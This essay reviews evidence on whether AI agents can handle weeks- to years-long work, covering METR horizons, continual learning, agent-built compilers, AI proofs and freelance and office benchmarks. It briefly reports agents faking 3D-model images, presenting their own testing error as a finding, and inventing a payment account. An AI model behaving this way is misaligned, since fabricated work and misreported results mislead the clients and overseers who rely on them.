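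But Naur's conclusion is too strong. New developers rescued many of the abandoned open-source projects in Avelino and colleagues' study, so people can often rebuild enough of a program's theory to continue. Some unwritten knowledge can also be extracted from records. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom had an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. The assistant had apparently learned habits of the best workers that nobody had put in a manual. However, support conversations are short and numerous, whereas a firm replaces its billing system perhaps once in a decade, so an AI would have far fewer examples to learn from.

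### Patel's argument and his change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this kind of learning is what AI lacks. His June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) draws on more than a hundred hours of trying to use language models in his business. He rated them five out of ten at tidying up transcripts, picking clips to post and helping write essays, which are all short tasks that involve only text. A new human employee might not have done better in the first week. But his video editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked, while the models did not improve.

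Patel compared a model's users to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next. No student would play well from reading the instructions, however good they became. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and that models that can't do this would not replace employees. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

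Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that simple retraining would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, and that learning wasn't the main obstacle in most other work. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI models can do the same, but they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt.

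The second weakness looks enormous in some comparisons. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have driven for millions. This exaggerates the gap, because the teenager has also had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving, and the public expects a driverless car to be safer than a teenager. AI models also have the advantage, which Patel stressed, that a company can combine what many copies of a model learn, so a thousand copies doing a thousand jobs could all benefit from each other's experience. This would help most with problems that many firms share, and least with those that only one firm has, such as the billing system's peculiar discounts.

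In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would soon release something they called continual learning, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. In the same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that either models would soon learn on the job, making it pointless to train them in advance on every piece of office software, or they wouldn't, and AGI was not imminent.

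By November 2026 Patel had found a third possibility. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Models had solved mathematical problems with checkable answers far sooner than he had expected, and he argues that AI research consists largely of similar problems. Companies care whether a new method makes training more efficient, which they can measure, and have little need for a deep theory of why it works.

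In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, eleven days later, he maintained that models still lack abilities for learning on the job and that these gaps "do in fact impair their productivity". He said GPT-6 can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor". He no longer infers from this that AGI must be far away. He now expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems as generally capable as people.

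Daniel Kokotajlo had made much the same argument in reply to the 2025 essay. He gave learning on the job an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because AI that could program better than people would speed up the necessary research. Patel's new view gives little support to the analogy with human workers, because it implies that an agent can become superb at work with measurable results before it can do what an ordinary employee does over six months, and that AI research will have to close the gap.

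One objection to Patel is that researchers first have to define what they want to measure, which may be most of the work. He replies that general measures of learning exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. Researchers could improve models on such a measure without knowing about video editing. But a model that learned games quickly might still be slow to learn an editor's taste.

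### How a model can improve after training

The simplest way to teach a model something new is to put examples in its context window. Its parameters stay the same, but the examples affect what it writes. Patel noticed this while writing an essay with a model. Its first few suggestions were bad, but after he had rewritten several paragraphs and shown it the results, it began to suggest good ones. It lost everything it had learned when the session ended. Some forecasters think such learning could be enough once a window can hold years of work.

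*CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn unfamiliar material, such as the rules of an invented legal system, in this way. Ten models completed 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, completed 23.7%. Each task had about 17 requirements, and a model had to meet all of them. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would complete about 24% of the tasks, so the low scores are compatible with models learning most of the material and missing a detail or two. The scores also predate the leading models of late 2026.

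An agent can carry such learning from one session to the next by writing down what worked after a task, so that the scaffold can show it those notes next time. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Dynamic Cheatsheet* with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it found that a short program could search for the answer and saved the program in its notes.

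That lesson fits in a few lines and works every time. Lessons that are longer or less reliable are easier to lose. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that kept rewriting its notes as it worked. At one point it condensed more than 18,000 tokens of notes into 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Patel had a similar problem with a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement because its summary left out the reason for the change. Zhang and colleagues' solution was to add and edit separate entries instead of rewriting all the notes.

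A developer can also change the model itself by retraining it on its work. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and then updated its parameters by training on them. When it later answered questions without seeing the passage, its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47% after training on notes that it had learned to write well. But as the model studied more passages, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

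Forgetting was still a problem in September 2026, when Patel discussed it with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese report of the conversation, 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tests a new version of its model on an internal benchmark every five hours and releases it only if it has improved. O'Neill said that making many small updates for a single firm or task is harder, because after hundreds of them a model trained to imitate examples starts to lose its general abilities.

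Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the parameters only slightly, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, another of the researchers, explained that the model learns only whether an answer was right. If an agent on the billing system received one such result each working day, after a year it would have at most 250 bits of information, equivalent to about 31 characters of stored text. A programmer learns more than that from one email from the finance department. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to teaching skills that a model can practise thousands of times than to teaching facts about a particular firm.

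The last group of methods updates a model while it is working. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek and colleagues gave a small model puzzles that each came with a few solved examples, and trained it briefly on variations of those examples before it answered. This raised its accuracy as much as sixfold, to 53% on one set of puzzles. The researchers then discarded the changes, so the model never became better at puzzles in general. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues let the changes build up over a long document. On texts of 128,000 tokens, their model predicted the text as well as an ordinary model and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was much worse at finding a particular detail, so like a person who remembers the gist of what they read, it would still have needed the documents.

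Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about forgetting. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that regularly replaces a few little-used parts of a network with fresh ones. The published evidence mostly concerns a different problem, which is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, accuracy on each new task in a long series of image-recognition tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th. Continual backprop prevented the decline, but that doesn't show it can preserve old knowledge, and these networks were far smaller than a language model.

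For now, companies mostly improve their agents by replacing the model. Millidge noted that continuing to train the same model brings less and less improvement, so developers keep starting again with a new one. A firm that began its billing system with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 could have switched in September to Opus 5.5, which did far better on Cuadron and Gupta's chains, a larger improvement than few employees make in four months. But the new model's only information about the firm's discounts would come from the code and the old model's notes. The three researchers expect such updates to become weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

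### Whether one month is enough

Kwa and colleagues suggest that a month might be enough to become an insider. If so, an agent with a one-month horizon could start work on the billing system by learning for a month, then do the rest of the year's work as an insider would.

Agents have some advantages over new hires. They read much faster, and they already know the tools that METR's contractors had to look up. If a person needs only an hour or two to get started in an unfamiliar codebase, agents with 27-hour horizons may already be able to do it. The one-month figure is rough, however. Kwa and colleagues note that onboarding can last from a few weeks to more than a year, and that employees often become worth their pay partway through. Zhou and Mockus's programmers were still improving after three years.

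A one-month horizon on METR's tasks would also be weak evidence of this ability, because METR designed the tasks to need little context. An agent could do 167 hours' worth of work on a self-contained program and learn nothing useful for the next one. Jin and colleagues came closer to testing this ability when they let agents keep their whole conversation from earlier bugs in the same program. Keeping it hardly helped, but each series had about three bugs, so there was little to learn. A better test would give an agent a hundred jobs in one codebase, then compare its performance on the last ten with a fresh copy's.

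An agent must also keep what it has learned. Suppose it had to spend the first 40 hours of every 167-hour month relearning the billing system from its notes. It would lose about a quarter of its time, which the firm could easily tolerate given how fast agents work. The loss would be much worse if some of the knowledge took six months of experience to acquire and couldn't be recorded in notes. The agent would then start every month as a competent newcomer and never acquire that knowledge.

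## How AI agents fare on work that would take people weeks to years

Agents are now good enough at a day's work to test the comparison with people directly. Under METR's formula with b equal to 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 77% of tasks that take people eight hours, 14% of those that take a working month and 1% of those that take a working year. If length stops mattering once a worker is competent, the success rates on month-long and year-long tasks should be much closer to the rate on eight-hour tasks. A difference that large should show up even in rough evidence if the long tasks resemble the short ones in other ways, but they usually don't.

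### METR's harder tasks

METR's older suite had become too easy for the best models, so Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks in their November 2026 tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR estimates that people would need far longer for the new tasks than for the old ones. Skilled people attempted some of the coding and optimization tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. This is limited support for an unbounded horizon in the relative sense. But it is impractical for METR to pay someone to spend a year on a test, so nobody knows whether the models would keep their lead on tasks that long.

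Short testing periods add to the difficulty. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it on five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that time an agent may do work that would take a person months, but nobody could time a person doing the same work before the testing period ended, so human times for the longest tasks will probably remain estimates.

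Models did worse where no program could score the result. In one task they had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently be borderline acceptable without being one METR would use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging an argument presumably takes minutes, so the task's length can't be what made it hard.

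In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Of the 19 software tasks rated at over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, because agents had already come so far by February and ten more months of fast progress were likely. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is much closer to the January forecast. METR's new tasks are harder than the ones Cotra had in mind, so the higher forecast may yet be right for the old kind of task, but the November figure is not evidence that horizons are rising rapidly towards infinity.

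The shape of the trend doesn't give one either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight growth curves to METR's horizons and three other measures, and tested how well each curve predicted later results. One was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. For METR's horizons and two of the other measures, the best predictions overall came from two steady trends, an earlier one for ordinary models and one two to three times as fast for models that reason at length before answering. That single change of pace was enough to explain the data, but several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the April analysis doesn't rule out the growth that the AI Futures Project expects.

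### Programs that would take people years

The best evidence that task length can stop mattering comes from software tasks whose results are easy to check. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that in March 2026 public models already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if the tasks needed no new ideas and the agent could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while he had expected it to be four times.

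He also predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. This gap is much wider than on METR's curve with b equal to 1, where the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is a working year of 2,000 hours and the 90% horizon is two working days, b is about 0.45, and the agent completes 92% of one-day tasks, 50% of one-year tasks and 26% of ten-year tasks. Lifland was looking for this slower decline in success with task length in METR's data but had not yet found it.

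Greenblatt based his view partly on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. His agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. On one project, they built a program that in some respects beat a large commercial program or came close to matching it, but it had bugs and lacked some features. On the other, they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code quality was low in both projects.

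The agents also had help from Greenblatt, who spent an hour or two writing guidance, much of it reusable, on what to aim for and how to measure it. He had to restate their priorities, tell them to keep going when they treated the work as finished, and get them to clean up their code. He thought that 15 minutes of tips a day would have helped a lot, because the mistakes were often obvious to someone who barely knew the project. He was in effect their manager, though he had much less to do than the manager of the programmer on the billing system.

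A compiler built by agents at Anthropic is better documented. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run, in about two weeks and at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel. But it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimization turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

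Carlini put a great deal of effort into the tests and the scaffold, though he wrote none of the compiler. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, he had them compile most of the files with GCC and only a few with their own compiler, so that each agent could find a different fault. C also has a detailed published standard, and GCC can be used to check how the compiler should behave in almost any case. The programmer replacing the billing system can compare the new system with the old one, but the finance department sometimes wants the old system's results changed.

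In other large programs built in early 2026, agents also had an existing product or a public standard to aim at. Cotra mentions a web browser and a port of the game SimCity, along with the compiler, as highly specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. The port took four days.

It is unclear whether such programs count as long tasks. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make progress on software of any size by chaining these tasks. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

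One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed rating a task by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. A program that would take one person three years might take a good team three months, so it would count as a three-month task. This would bring Greenblatt's cases closer to METR's results without anyone having to conclude that task length no longer matters.

His other projects went less well. On a research task that involved improving something experts had already optimized, his agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. On safety research, they could handle parts that would take a person a day to a few weeks, and the main obstacle was poor judgment. The same agents, with the same kind of scaffold, got months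 further on one type of work than on another.

### Proofs that took people decades to miss

The most extreme results are in mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, whose definitions look almost the same. A computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications even when the table is large, but the proofs show that no method this efficient exists for the permanent. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that can be checked in the proof-checking language Lean.

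METR's scale cannot place this task, because it takes human times from successful attempts and no person had solved the problem. The problem stayed open for about 47 years, but that does not measure the task's length, since it depends on how many people worked on it and how hard. If the human time were treated as infinite, METR's formula would give every agent with a finite horizon a zero chance of success. A single proof by an agent would then contradict any finite horizon METR published for it, even though the same agent might still fail at a day of ordinary work.

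The result shows that agents can solve very hard problems, but it doesn't show that they can do very long tasks, such as ones that take 47 years. A proof may need a rare idea followed by a few days of careful work. A mathematician who fails for ten years may spend most of them on ideas that lead nowhere, and an agent that finds the right idea sooner doesn't have to keep a project on track for a decade.

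Checking also allows a company to discard failures. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and makes 500 independent attempts. It has a 99% chance of at least one success, and Lean can pick out the valid proof. Real attempts are less independent, but even a few different approaches help. A company can't have 500 agents each replace its billing system and keep the best version, because it would need a reliable way to tell which one was best, and trying them all out would expose customers to the worse ones.

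Still, the proofs weaken one version of the claim that people have long horizons and agents don't. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Wiles spent seven years proving, is a standard example of a problem that only sustained human effort could solve. If AI can solve such problems without sustained effort, they are no longer good examples of work that requires a long horizon.

### Freelance projects and office work

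Results differ on ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers have completed, including architectural drawings, video editing and data analysis. Human reviewers compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

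Even the best agent fails on most of the projects, though most of them are not especially long. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the index by 新智元, gives a median human time of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. An agent with a 27-hour horizon and a b of 1 should complete about 70% of tasks at the median length. If length were the main obstacle, Fable 5.2 would do much better.

新智元 reports a more direct finding from July, when the best score was 16.1%. Across the index as a whole, projects that take people longer are not harder for AI, although longer tasks are harder in fields such as programming. Taken at face value, this is close to an unbounded horizon in the absolute sense, except that success levels off at a low rate. But the projects also differ in kind, which could hide a real effect of length within each field. For example, an agent that can manage a long data analysis may fail at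 a short animation. The index also has few projects that take people months.

Progress on the index has been at least as fast as on METR's tasks. The odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, a factor of 27, in just over a year. On METR's curve with b equal to 1, the odds on a given task are the horizon divided by the task's length (h/t), so the same rise would require nearly five doublings of the horizon, or one every 2.6 months. This conversion only puts the two trends on one scale, since length doesn't seem to be what makes these projects hard. Some of the rise also came from better scaffolds and bigger budgets. By July, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, and the other new models $50.

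A human score on this index would mean little. The index contains only projects that a professional finished, so people would score at or near 100%. Clients who hire a freelancer at random surely have a lower success rate, and the agents' 41.3% should be compared with that rate.

AI reviewers were a poor substitute for human ones. They overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. An agent that can't open the file and see what is wrong also can't repeatedly check and correct its own work, which is what makes agents so effective on compilers.

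Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

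The models did better at clearly defined work than at work that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still drew a cluttered chart where a human designer drew a simple one. It could have made this mistake in an hour of work as easily as in a month. Epoch also removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the staff now partly automate it. Removing tasks that AI has mastered will tend to keep the average down. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next two leading models did not meet the standard for employees either.

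Figures from inside AI companies suggest that AI agents' horizons are much shorter on ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google with the METR horizons expected from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% reliability, his ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes on Google's, while the same models' benchmark scores would suggest more than six hours. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

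Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had estimated the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen work at AI companies at only a factor of two or three. Both figures could be right if Greenblatt meant 50% reliability. For an agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 50% horizon of nine hours, b would be about 0.36. Its success would depend only weakly on task length, because it would often fail short tasks for other reasons.

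One such reason, which Naam discusses, is that some requests may be impossible. If 15% are, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed 80% of the time overall. With b equal to 1, its 80% horizon is then a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. The programmer would fail at impossible requests too, so a fair comparison needs people's results on the same requests.

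### Shops, games and other work without an end

In some trials, an agent has to keep something going, which is more like running a business than finishing a program. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy on its own.

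Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended the simulation with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, for five hours. But its worst run ended below $500, and every model failed in some runs. A typical failure began when an agent wrongly believed a delivery had arrived, a mistake a person would soon recover from. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so running out of context probably wasn't the cause.

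Later models rarely collapse like this. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was ending a simulated year in a harder version of the simulation with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make around $63,000. An agent can therefore stay coherent for a simulated year and still run the business poorly, which is a different failing from a short horizon.

Real customers are harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost after a customer asked for one as a joke, gave discounts to almost anyone who wanted them, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A second phase with newer models mostly turned a profit, though staff could still talk the agent into bad deals. Anthropic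 credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before it quoted a price.

In the AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, several agents, each with its own computer, work towards shared goals while the public watches. Their first goal, in April 2025, was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000 in a month. No group of people has had the same goal under the same conditions, so the figure is hard to judge.

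Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025 with the help of a scaffold that read the game's map for it. Its first complete run took 813 hours, and a later one took about half as long. People usually need about 25 to 30 hours. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, not the agent, so by its rules Gemini had completed a task more than ten times as long as the best horizon METR had measured at that point. This was possible because mistakes in the game are almost never permanent. A player who loses a battle goes back to the last town and tries again. Claude Fable 5 has since finished a similar game without such aids. That shows progress in reading the screen and keeping track of a goal, but it is weaker evidence about projects where a bad decision can't be undone months later.

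### Length or ease of checking

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Reinforcement learning helps explain it, because a company can train a model on thousands of programs that either pass or fail their tests, but it is hard to do the same with choices of research direction, where results may take years to appear and people may disagree about them. The agent also gets less help while it works, since it can't run a test to see whether a plan was wise. Greenblatt thinks this second disadvantage is larger. In his view, the gap between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only its trainers can check is bigger than the gap between the latter and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

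Most of the evidence mixes length with ease of checking, so it helps to separate them:

| | Easy for the agent to check | Hard for the agent to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days of human time | About half of 27-hour tasks completed | 41.3% of freelance projects; no Epoch task up to standard |
| Months or years | A compiler and other large programs, with defects; proofs | Simulated and real shops, with mixed results |

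In the left-hand column, agents perform only slightly worse on work that takes years than on work that takes days, which is surprising. Their performance drops much more between the left-hand and right-hand columns, even when the work takes a day. This suggests that, for the tasks agents have attempted so far, difficulty of checking is a bigger obstacle than length.

The two obstacles probably multiply in the bottom right, though, because a long project gives an unnoticed mistake more time to do damage.

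The large programs best distinguish the three positions. They are hard to explain if agents lack abilities that all long work requires, and are expected if length stops mattering for a competent worker. Someone who thinks short-task skill doesn't carry over in AI can reply that the agents relied on the tests and the existing product where a person would have used judgment. This is fair, but it narrows the claim to work without such tests. The narrower claim has support from the coding benchmarks in which agents, who never saw the hidden tests, do worse on a sequence of changes than on the same changes made separately.

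The results on the freelance projects and Epoch's tasks are evidence against a simple form of each view. Agents that complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks fail at much ordinary work that takes people a day or two, so passing short tests doesn't make an agent competent at a day's work in general. But agents also fail at short work, so these failures aren't evidence of a special weakness at long work. A supporter of the comparison with people can reply that the prediction applies only to agents that are like the programmer, which these are not yet.

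METR's trend is consistent with all three positions. Horizons could double every 3.6 months before a sudden jump, or keep doubling for years, and people's own limits don't affect the pace. The proofs are also consistent with all three, because they show more about the difficulty of the work than about its length. None of these results gives much support to the view that human horizons are finite, since hardly any of them include people who tried the same long task and failed.

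Evidence on long work that is hard to check will also arrive slowly. A firm that gives an agent its billing system in January finds out in December how well the agent did. By then, if METR's trend continues, the newest agents will have horizons ten times as long as that of the agent the firm chose.
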